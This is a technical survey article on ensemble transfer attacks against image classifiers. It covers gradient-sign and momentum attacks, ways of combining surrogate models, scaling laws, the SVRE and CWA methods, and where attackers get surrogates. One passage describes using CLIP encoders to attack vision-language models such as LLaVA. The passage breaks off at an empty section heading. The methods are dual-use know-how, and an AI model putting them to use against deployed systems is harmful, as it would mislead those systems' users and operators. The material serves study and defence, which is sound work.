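# Ensemble transfer attacks when surrogate models are hard to obtain

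## Transfer attacks, surrogate models and query access

A transfer attack is a way to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output when the attacker cannot inspect that model. The attacker uses a different model whose parameters are available, called the surrogate model, to compute an input that misleads it, and then sends the same input to the model under attack, called the target model (or "victim" in many papers). Transferability is the degree to which inputs that mislead the surrogate also mislead the target. The model pool is the set of all surrogates an attacker holds, and an ensemble attack computes one input against several of them at once.

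Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The usual test bed is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred transfer attacks on such classifiers and compares them under common settings.

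### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. In a widely reproduced case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, then classified the photograph as a gibbon, although it still looked like a panda to people. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example.

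What counts as a slight change is a matter of convention. Researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, and usually limit the change in each pixel value to at most ε (the "maximum norm", $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$). With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 120 on a 0 to 255 scale may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used 8/255 in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, while Wang and colleagues allowed 16/255, and success rates measured under the two budgets are not comparable. The budget also doesn't determine whether a person would notice the change. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 23 transfer attacks with five measures of visibility and a user study. Attacks under the same budget differed widely in visibility, and nearly all of them left more visible traces than the plain iterative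 attack used as the baseline.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance, such as "gibbon", and is much harder to transfer. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a targeted transfer rate of at most about 20% for a standard momentum attack. Wang and colleagues ran their targeted attacks for 300 steps and their untargeted attacks for 10.

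The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that make the target model produce the wrong output the attacker wants. For untargeted attacks, this rate can overstate the attack's effect, because the target also makes mistakes on unchanged images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* by using only images that every model in their experiment classified correctly before the attack.

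### Computing the change

The computation turns the training of a network around. In training, the images stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so as to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image so as to raise the loss:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

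Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the network and $L$ the loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label $t$ and instead minimises $L(f(x'),\,t)$ under the same limit.

The quickest approximate solution is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign of that entry is positive if raising the value would raise the loss and negative if lowering it would. The attacker ignores the size of the entries, keeps the signs, and moves every value by the full budget:

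$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),\,y)\big)$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that would work. In the last step, the attacker clips any pixel values below 0 or above 255 so that the result is a valid 8-bit image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

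Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small shifts are enough. The model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is $m$ and every input value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with $n$, even though the limit on each value stays the same. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so a budget of 8/255 can move the sum by about $4{,}700m$. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its contributions cancel on average. For a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the gradient-sign step is exactly the worst possible change, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a generous budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

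A deep network is not linear, and its gradient changes as the image moves. The iterated form of the attack therefore takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, computes a fresh gradient at each, and clips the image back whenever a value has strayed more than ε from the original. The momentum form adds a memory of earlier gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t),\,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t),\,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

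The division scales each new gradient to the same overall size before it is added to the running total $g$, which starts at zero. The decay factor $\mu$ (often 1.0) sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. Directions that recur from step to step build up in $g$, while those that appear once and then reverse largely cancel out. According to Zhao and colleagues, this matters for transfer because gradients from one network can lead the image into a local optimum that works against only that network, and momentum helps carry the image past it.

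The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows the effect. They computed untargeted examples on a single surrogate, ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on ResNet-50 and twelve other networks, five of which had defences. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT is a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture. The last column is the unweighted average over the twelve other networks, calculated from the benchmark's figures.

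| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Twelve other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 33.1% |

Taking ten plain steps misleads the surrogate almost every time but transfers worse than taking a single crude step. Adding momentum to the ten steps makes them transfer slightly better than the single step. The averages probably overstate all three attacks somewhat, because one of the defended networks has an error rate of about 40% under each of them and presumably misclassifies many of those images without any attack. GRA, a later gradient-based method in the same benchmark, transfers better than momentum, reaching 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT, also with ResNet-50 as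 the only surrogate.

### What the attacker sees

All of these methods need a gradient, which an attacker can compute only on a model whose parameters they have. With white-box access, the attacker sees the target's architecture, parameters, gradients and complete output, so they can compute the gradient on the target itself and don't need a surrogate.

Without that, the attacker may still be able to query the target, which means sending it an input and seeing its answer. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make, per input or in total. How much the attacker learns from each query depends on the form of the answer. With score feedback, the attacker sees a confidence value for every class, or the logits, which are the raw class scores from which the network calculates its probabilities. Suppose a small change to the panda picture lowers the confidence in "panda" from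 0.90 to 0.80. The label is still right, but the attacker now knows that the change helped and can build on it. With label feedback, the answer is "panda" both times, so the attacker learns only that the picture has not yet crossed the boundary to another class. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes how label-feedback attacks therefore start with an image that the target already gets wrong and move it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.

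In a pure transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target before sending the finished example. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this setting strictly as full access to one or more surrogates and zero queries to the target while computing the example. Query attacks are less stealthy because they need extensive contact with the target, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. An operator can flag a long run of slightly altered pictures. The literature uses the term "black-box" inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues apply it to everything short of white-box access, including transfer attacks, but note that a recent survey reserves it for query attacks and lists transfer attacks separately.

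An attacker without access to the target still has to know at least what task it performs, since transfer requires a surrogate that solves the same task. Attackers who train their own surrogate also need data. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, consider three cases: the attacker has the target's own training data, different data from the same distribution, or data from another distribution.

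### Why one network's adversarial examples mislead another

Goodfellow and colleagues used their linear account to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. On this account, a perturbation misleads a network if it has a positive dot product with the gradient of that network's loss and is large enough. Very many directions meet that condition, so adversarial examples are not rare, isolated points. An example that misleads one network therefore has a fair chance of misleading another.

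They also noticed that networks that misclassify the same adversarial example often give it the same wrong label, and proposed that all networks trained by the usual methods resemble the one linear classifier that fits the same data. To test this, they computed adversarial examples on a deep network and ran two shallow models on them. Where both the deep network and the shallow model were wrong, a linear (softmax) classifier gave the deep network's label in 84.6% of cases. A radial-basis-function network, which is far from linear and is confident only near the patterns it has learned, did so in 54.3%. They acknowledged that the hypothesis doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes.

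The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks all approximate a single linear classifier, looks doubtful for large modern classifiers. Such networks should have similar gradients, yet Yang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of only about 0.006 between the gradients of different ImageNet surrogates at the same step, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The weaker claim, that a slight agreement in direction is enough, fits that figure better, particularly if the agreement accumulates over many steps. Li and colleagues hypothesize that a network learns some knowledge that any solution of the task requires and some that is specific to its own architecture and training data, and that a perturbation transfers to the extent that it exploits the shared knowledge. The two kinds of knowledge cannot be measured directly.

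Several authors, including Liu and colleagues, treat transfer as a generalisation problem. The surrogates correspond to the training data, the adversarial example to the model fitted to them, and the target to the unseen test case. On this view, the ten plain steps in the table are a clear case of overfitting, because they score almost perfectly on the surrogate and poorly on other models.

How well an adversarial example transfers depends heavily on the pair of networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds and combined them into one classifier. It misclassified 91.1% of the examples computed against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those computed against only one. By contrast, examples transfer poorly between ResNet-50 and ViT. Transfer also depends on direction. Goodfellow and colleagues hardened a network by training it on adversarial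 examples. It misclassified 19.6% of the examples made against an ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made against the hardened one.

Surrogates with the same architecture and training data can still differ in how well their adversarial examples transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports an experiment with 102 such networks, in which two each served as a surrogate for attacking the other 100. Examples from one surrogate transferred noticeably better than examples from the other, although the two differed only in their random weights. An attacker with a single surrogate cannot tell beforehand whether it is a good one, and averaging over several is the obvious way to reduce that risk.

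Published ensemble attacks use anywhere from fewer than five surrogates to the 64 public models used by Liu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues call using fewer than five common practice, and *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) attributes this to the computation that larger ensembles require. Researchers disagree about whether a real attacker could assemble a pool of surrogates. Jin and colleagues call it "challenging to obtain multiple surrogate models in practical applications", while Yang and colleagues say the models can be downloaded.

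## How an ensemble attack works and what each added model contributes

An ensemble attack runs the same loop as an attack on one surrogate, except that the loss now depends on the outputs of every surrogate. With momentum, each step goes as follows:

1. Feed the current image to every surrogate.
2. Combine the outputs into a single loss.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the image, which means working backwards through every surrogate.
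4. Update the running total of gradients, move and clip the image as before, and start again.

Ten steps with four surrogates take 40 gradient computations, compared with 10 for a single surrogate. The surrogates may have quite different architectures, as long as they all classify the same kind of picture into the same list of labels.

### Three ways to combine the surrogates

The attacker can average the surrogates' losses, their probabilities or their logits. Let $T$ be the number of surrogates (in the formulas for a single surrogate, $T$ counted the steps). Surrogate $k$ gives label $y$ the probability $p_k(x,y)$ and has the logits $l_k(x)$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The three losses are

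$$L_{\text{losses}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{T} w_k \log p_k(x,y)$$

$$L_{\text{probabilities}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{T} w_k\, p_k(x,y)$$

$$L_{\text{logits}} = -\log\Big[\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{T} w_k\, l_k(x)\Big)\Big]_y$$

where the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Attackers usually set all weights to $1/T$.

The choice of what to average determines which surrogates influence the attack most. Suppose there are two surrogates and two classes, panda and gibbon. Surrogate A gives "panda" a probability of 0.999, while surrogate B, which the attack has already misled, gives it 0.2. An untargeted attack should concentrate on A, but a probability this close to 1 hardly responds to a small change in the logits, so A contributes almost no gradient. If the attacker averages losses, a small shift in B's logits counts 800 times as much as the same shift in A's. If the attacker averages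 probabilities, it counts 160 times as much. With averaged logits, both shifts count equally, because the softmax comes after the averaging. The drawback is that a network whose logits are on a larger scale dominates the average.

This is probably part of why averaging logits has worked best. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared the three methods on four ImageNet networks, attacking each network with the other three as surrogates. They used 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps with momentum. The table gives the untargeted success rates on the held-out network, next to the best result from any single surrogate.

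| Target | Best single surrogate | Three surrogates, losses | Three surrogates, probabilities | Three surrogates, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 69.8% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 62.1% | 72.5% | 77.4% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 54.9% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

Averaging logits instead of losses gains about 6 points on average. Having three surrogates matters more, since even the weakest way of combining them beats the best single surrogate by about 13 points.

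### The first ensemble attacks

Averaging probabilities came first, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Yanpei Liu and colleagues, 2016). They reasoned that an image that misleads several models is more likely to mislead another. They focused mainly on targeted attacks, which hardly transferred at the time. They downloaded five networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and chose 100 images that all five classified correctly. When they computed targeted examples on one network, each of the others gave the chosen label to at most 4% of them. When they used four networks, the fifth gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46%.

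Within that range, the three ResNets, each attacked with the other two among its surrogates, gave the chosen label to 38% to 46% of the images, compared with 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. So a large part of the gain seems to depend on having a surrogate similar to the target. The images were also visibly altered. The root-mean-square change was about 30 on the 0 to 255 scale, while a budget of 16/255 lets no pixel value change by more than 16. The attacks on one surrogate had changed the images less, by about 23, but Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that larger changes did not make those attacks transfer better. In the untargeted case, the ensemble attack did better with less distortion. The fifth network classified at most 6% of the images correctly after a change of about 17, compared with 5% to 39% after a change of about 23 computed on one network.

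Dong and colleagues then combined averaged logits with momentum and won both attack tracks of a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), lists ensembles as a strategy for attackers who cannot query the target. The winning untargeted entry used eight networks, one of them weighted a quarter as much as the others. The targeted entry used five networks when the perturbation budget was 8/255 or more but only two when it was smaller, so the winners did not always use every model they had.

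The same work showed that ensembles help against adversarially trained networks, which are trained on adversarial examples. With a single ordinary surrogate, the success rate never exceeded 26.1% on any of the three such networks tested. With six surrogates and twenty steps, it ranged from 23.3% to 40.3% across the three targets, and was higher for each target than with the best single surrogate. Two of the six surrogates were themselves adversarially trained, so the gain comes partly from their similarity to the targets and not only from the number of surrogates.

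### How success grows with the number of surrogates

These experiments compare one surrogate with a handful. To see what happens further along, Chuan Liu and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 64 in powers of two. Their pool consisted of public image classifiers from the Torchvision and Timm libraries, drawn at random for each ensemble. They attacked seven other classifiers, including Swin and ConvNeXt models, with 100 images, a budget of 8/255 and five target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird). All attacks in the main experiment were targeted. They found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly follows

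$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

The constant $C$ is the success rate with one surrogate, and $\alpha$ determines how much each doubling of the ensemble adds. According to Chuan Liu and colleagues, $C$ varies with the attack settings, the target and the chosen label, but for a given label, $\alpha$ depends only on the target's architecture.

An invented example shows what such a law means for an attacker. Suppose one surrogate gives a success rate of 20% and every doubling adds 10 points:

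| Surrogates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The second surrogate adds 10 points. The last 32 in a pool of 64 also add 10 points in total, or about 0.3 points each. An attacker with four surrogates already gets a third of the gain available from 64, but under this law, an attacker who needs an 80% success rate must use more than four.

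The law cannot hold indefinitely, because in the example it would give a success rate of 100% with 256 surrogates and 110% with 512. Chuan Liu and colleagues met this limit in their untargeted test. At larger budgets, the success rate soon approached 100% and stayed there, so they had to cut the budget to 2/255 to see a straight line. For an untargeted attack with an ordinary budget, adding more than a few surrogates may therefore not help.

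The measurements also fit the law only loosely. The mean squared error for the five labels lies between 0.0023 and 0.0040 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical measurement is 5 to 6 percentage points off the line. Chuan Liu and colleagues report a total improvement of over 30% on ordinary classifiers. If that means percentage points, each of the six doublings adds a little over 5 points on average, about the size of the typical error. The upward trend over the whole range is clear, but the data aren't precise enough to show whether it is exactly logarithmic. With few surrogates, the results also vary widely depending on which models are drawn, so the choice of models can matter more than adding one.

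Larger ensembles also succeed more often against defended targets. Chuan Liu and colleagues used the same surrogates, nearly all undefended, to attack two adversarially trained networks and four systems that clean or compress the image before classifying it. The larger ensembles raised the success rate by more than 20% on the adversarially trained networks and by more than 30% on DiffPure, which removes the perturbation with an image-generating diffusion model. The rate rose by more than 70% on another system, which removes noise with a trained network. They also report rising success rates against commercial multimodal systems, using image encoders as surrogates.

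### Why the gain should shrink

The analogy between surrogates and training data suggests a reason for the diminishing returns. Imagine a population of all the models that the target might be, and let $\bar L(x)$ be the average attack loss over that population (low when the models give the label the attacker wants). The best possible adversarial example $x^*$ minimises $\bar L$. The attacker can only minimise the average over $T$ surrogates, and so finds a slightly different example $\hat x$. Chuan Liu and colleagues prove that, if the surrogates are independent random draws from the population and $\hat x$ approaches $x^*$ as $T$ grows, then

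$$\|\hat x - x^*\| \sim \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar L(\hat x) - \bar L(x^*) \sim \frac{1}{T}$$

The population loss has its minimum at $x^*$, so the gradients of the individual models at that point average to zero over the population. In a sample of $T$ models, the average gradient at $x^*$ is usually not exactly zero, but by the central limit theorem its typical size shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. This shifts the minimizer of the ensemble loss, $\hat x$, away from $x^*$ by a proportional distance. Near $x^*$ the population loss rises with the square of the distance, so the excess loss at $\hat x$ shrinks as $1/T$, and doubling the number of models halves it.

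Under the theorem, the loss approaches a floor as surrogates are added, which is the loss of the best common example, whereas the measured logarithmic law has no such limit. Chuan Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their public models, all pretrained on ImageNet, do not strictly meet the theorem's assumption of independent draws. They treat the theorem as a sign of convergence, not as an explanation of their measurements.

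Two further points weaken the connection. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero at the optimum, which holds only if the perturbation limit doesn't constrain the optimum, and in a real attack many pixel values end up exactly at the limit. The constants are also very large. For the usual classification loss, the derivation gives an expected excess loss of about $D/(2T)$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $T$ is the number of surrogates. With 150,528 values and 64 surrogates this is 1,176, while the losses in the experiment range from 0 to about 10. The theorem describes how the error shrinks once $T$ is much larger than 64.

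### Similar models count for less

The independence assumption matters because public models have much in common. The 64 networks in the scaling study come from only 26 families and include eight RegNets and seven VGGs. If the attacker already has six VGGs, adding a seventh does little to keep the attack from relying on weaknesses that only VGGs share.

A standard formula from statistics gives an idea of the size of the effect. For a given adversarial example, the loss on each surrogate differs from the population average by some random amount with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose these deviations have a correlation of $\rho$ for every pair of surrogates. The variance of the ensemble's average loss is then

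$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\,\big(1 + (T-1)\rho\big)$$

With $n$ independent surrogates it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of surrogates:

$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

| Surrogates | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 64 | 15.4 | 3.2 |

With a correlation of 0.3, twenty surrogates are equivalent to about three independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about 3.3. The correlations in the table are invented for illustration. A real pool would have high correlations within a family and lower ones between families. Chuan Liu and colleagues measured steady gains up to 64 surrogates, which suggests that their pool did not follow the pattern in the right-hand column.

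The correlation in this formula is between the models' losses, and gradient similarity can't be used in its place. Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular to each other, and Yang and colleagues later measured a similarly low cosine similarity of 0.006. If $\rho$ were 0.006, 64 surrogates would count as 46, and nearly every model would seem to add something new. But the gradient only describes the loss very close to the image. Yanpei Liu and colleagues also moved an image over longer distances, along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and recorded where each network stopped giving the correct label. These boundaries lined up closely across all five networks. Networks with perpendicular gradients can therefore fail in much the same places, and their losses can be strongly correlated.

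Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, developed a theory that allows for such dependence. They define the transferability error of an adversarial example as the gap between its expected loss over the population of models and the highest expected loss that any example within the budget could reach. (Here the attacker wants a high loss, as in an untargeted attack.) For a classifier with a single output $f$, a correct label $y$ of 1 or −1 and a squared loss, the error splits into

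$$\text{transferability error} = \text{constant} - \underbrace{(\bar f - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output over the population. This follows from the usual division of a mean squared error into a squared bias and a variance. If the correct label is 1 and two models output −0.8 and −0.2, for instance, the average output is −0.5, the vulnerability is 2.25, the diversity is 0.09, and the mean loss is their sum, 2.34.

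Experiments by Yao and colleagues give little reason to choose surrogates because they disagree, since the variance term in the formula was small. They trained 54 small networks on three datasets of small pictures (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and used up to 18 of them at once to attack a larger network, ResNet-18. The success rate rose with the number of surrogates, but the variance was only about a tenth of the loss as the attack progressed. When they added surrogates on CIFAR-10, the variance was about a hundredth of the vulnerability and sometimes fell. A varied ensemble can still help by producing an example that raises the vulnerability term for models outside the ensemble.

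The case for variety rests more on a second result, an upper limit on the transferability error that holds with a chosen probability of at least $1-\delta$. With the constants collected into $c$ and $c'$, it reads

$$\text{transferability error} \;\le\; 4R_T + \sqrt{\frac{c}{T}\,\ln\frac{c'H}{\delta}}$$

$R_T$ measures how flexible the surrogates are, meaning how closely their losses on some input can follow a random pattern of plus and minus signs. For simple feed-forward networks with bounded weights, it falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and smaller weights make the bound tighter. $H$ measures the dependence between the surrogates' parameters and equals 1 when they are independent. More surrogates, less dependence and simpler surrogates therefore all lower the limit. But making the surrogates too simple can reduce transferability. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in their conference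 slides that transferability first rose and then fell as they loosened a cap on the weights.

The dependence term can cancel the benefit of adding surrogates. If $\ln H$ grows in proportion to $T$, the square root stops shrinking, much as the effective number of surrogates levels off. This limit is sometimes too pessimistic. If surrogates come in dependent pairs, with each pair independent of the others, the square root stops shrinking even though every new pair adds information. Chuan Liu and colleagues object that Yao and colleagues did not test large ensembles and had to train their own networks to get enough diversity. Liu and colleagues' own experiment uses a large pool of realistic models, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

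### When the gradients cancel

A larger ensemble also makes an effective attack harder to compute. If 64 gradients of equal length are perpendicular to each other, their average has an eighth of that length, and its cosine similarity with each of them is also one eighth. The best step against the whole ensemble is then only slightly effective against any one model. Yanpei Liu and colleagues suspected this effect when single-step attacks on their ensemble failed to mislead some of the surrogates.

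Surrogates' gradients can cancel one another, a problem Chuan Liu and colleagues call gradient conflict. When they ran the standard momentum attack with 1 to 30 surrogates, the gradient after ten steps shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew. They conclude that the optimisation comes to a standstill. That seems too strong, because the momentum attack rescales every gradient and then uses only its signs, so a short gradient still produces a full-sized step. More probably, when most of the gradients cancel, the signs of the remainder give little information about how to mislead any particular model. In their own experiments, the momentum attack's success rate continued to rise with the number of surrogates, though it stayed below that of methods designed to reduce the conflict.

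One of those methods is the stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE), which Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, adapted from a technique for training networks. At each step the attacker computes the ensemble's gradient $g_{\text{ens}}$ at the current image $x_t$, then makes a copy $\tilde x$ of the image and moves it in a series of trial steps. Every trial step uses one randomly chosen surrogate $k$ and the corrected gradient

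$$\tilde g = g_{\text{ens}} + \big(\nabla L_k(\tilde x) - \nabla L_k(x_t)\big)$$

The bracketed term is only the change in the surrogate's gradient since the trial began. The subtraction removes whatever was peculiar to that surrogate at the starting point, but the attacker still learns how the loss curves farther from that point. After the trial steps, the attacker discards the copy and uses the accumulated gradients to take one real step from $x_t$.

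With three surrogates and momentum, SVRE raised the average success rate on a fourth network from 84.1% to 93.6%. The gain was larger for the plain iterative attack (62.8% to 79.0%) and smaller for an attack that already used several image transformations (97.1% to 98.3%). Xiong and colleagues set the number of trial steps to four times the number of surrogates. Each trial step needs two gradients, so SVRE needs nine times as much computation as the plain ensemble attack, regardless of ensemble size. The extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because the plain attack got worse when they gave it more steps.

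The Common Weakness Attack (CWA), from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, takes a different view of the problem. Near the point $p_k$ where the attack on surrogate $k$ works best, the loss is approximately

$$L_k(p_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - p_k)^\top H_k\,(x - p_k)$$

where $H_k$ is now the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. An adversarial example should do well on all the models if it lies close to every $p_k$ and if the loss is flat there, since a small mismatch then costs little. Treating the two conditions separately requires the assumption that distance and curvature are uncorrelated.

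Each step of CWA addresses both conditions. To find flat regions, the attacker first moves the image a little in the wrong direction and computes the following gradients from this less favourable point. To get close to every $p_k$, the attacker then takes a small step on each surrogate in turn, starting from where the previous step ended. The attacker uses the total displacement as the direction of the real step. Because each surrogate's gradient is computed after the steps on earlier surrogates, the procedure favours directions on which the gradients agree.

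Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who devised CWA, tested it with six surrogates on 31 target models at a budget of 16/255. CWA needs about twice as many gradients per step as the momentum attack, but even with only five steps, its average success rate was higher than that of the competing methods. The part that uses the surrogates in turn helped most when one surrogate resembled the target. Four of the six surrogates were ordinary ResNets and one was a vision transformer. On the target ViT-B/16, also a vision transformer, this part raised the success rate by nearly 30% compared with the momentum attack. The researchers explain that in a plain average, the ResNets outweigh the one surrogate that carries the relevant information.

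An added model's contribution depends on the attack algorithm as well as on the model. In the scaling study, Chuan Liu and colleagues got the straight line with SVRE and CWA, but not with the momentum attack. Their main results come from CWA combined with random changes to the image's frequency content, so an attacker who only averages 64 networks should expect less benefit.

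## Where surrogate models come from and where they are missing

A large ensemble is useful only to an attacker who can obtain the models for it. Yang and colleagues see no difficulty in obtaining them and consider it "meaningless to restrict the number of models". Li and colleagues, by contrast, write that pretrained models are "often scarce" for "novel or specialized datasets", so an attacker who wants an ensemble has to train several networks from scratch, which can be impractical with limited resources.

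Both claims can be true because they concern different tasks, but neither group tested its claim on tasks where it is in doubt. Yang and colleagues took all their surrogates from public ImageNet classifiers. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and public models are plentiful for both. Li and colleagues therefore assume, without testing it, that surrogates are scarce for other tasks. Whether they are right depends on how an attacker could get a surrogate for each task.

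An attacker who cannot query the target has three options:

| Route | Data and labels | Computing power | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download a pretrained model | None for training | Enough to run the model and compute gradients | Loading models from different libraries and matching their input sizes and label lists |
| Fine-tune a public model | Some labelled examples of the task | Enough to train a large model briefly | Picking a suitable starting model and training settings |
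| Train from scratch | Labelled examples of every class | Little for tables of numbers, a lot for large image or speech models | Choosing the architecture, input features and training settings |

An attacker with query access can also build a copy of the target from its outputs. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) gives the example of Devil's Whisper, which used such a copy to attack commercial voice assistants.

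### Downloading a model

Surrogates for image classification are easy to download. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) gathered 190 classifiers for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 from the PyTorch software library, a GitHub repository and RobustBench, a public collection of models with defences against adversarial examples. Of these, 181 worked with all nine attacks in the study. Some of the other nine ran out of memory, and others had architectures built only for running a finished model, so they did not work with an attack that trains its surrogate further.

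The extra models raise the attack's success rate. When Yang and colleagues ran the ordinary momentum attack with four surrogates, it succeeded in 72.6% of cases on average across eight targets, compared with 93.2% when they used all 20 of their downloaded models. The rate on the vision transformer ViT-Base rose from 54.7% to 85.5%, although all 20 surrogates were convolutional networks. The surrogates came from only eight architecture families and included four ResNets, four VGGs and four DenseNets, so the effective number of models was probably well below 20.

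Public CLIP-style image encoders are also plentiful. A CLIP model learns from captioned pictures to represent an image and its description by similar vectors. It can classify an image by comparing the image's vector with those of the possible labels, so it does not need a fixed label list. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) assembled pools of 16, 32 and 64 such encoders and computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image, with a budget of 12/255. They tested it on nine other encoders. Their success rate is the proportion of the target's normal accuracy that the pattern destroys.

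| Encoders in the pool | 1 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 encoders, and doubling the pool from 32 to 64 adds only 2 points. The attack used a changing selection of at most 16 encoders at a time, so these figures do not measure the effect of running all 64 together. The encoders in the pool differed in training data as well as architecture. The ten that the attack selected most often were trained on several collections of captioned images, whereas most public ImageNet classifiers share a single training set.

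The same encoders also work as surrogates for larger systems. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, pass the image through a CLIP encoder before a language model processes it. Huang and colleagues tested their pattern on four of these systems and left the systems' own encoders out of the pool. With the pool of 64 surrogates instead of one, the success rate for image captions rose from 18.9% to 64.1% on BLIP2 and from 9.4% to 29.6% on LLaVA. An attacker may therefore have many surrogates for part of a system even if no complete model like it is public.

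An attacker with many models to download can still build a poor ensemble. According to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), which concerns object detectors, attackers often choose surrogates by intuition or at random and end up with models that process images in much the same way. It proposes starting with the two models whose gradients differ most and repeatedly adding the one least similar to those already chosen. This may help with near-duplicates, but the boundary measurements by Yanpei Liu and colleagues suggest that gradient similarity is an imperfect guide.

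### Fine-tuning a public model

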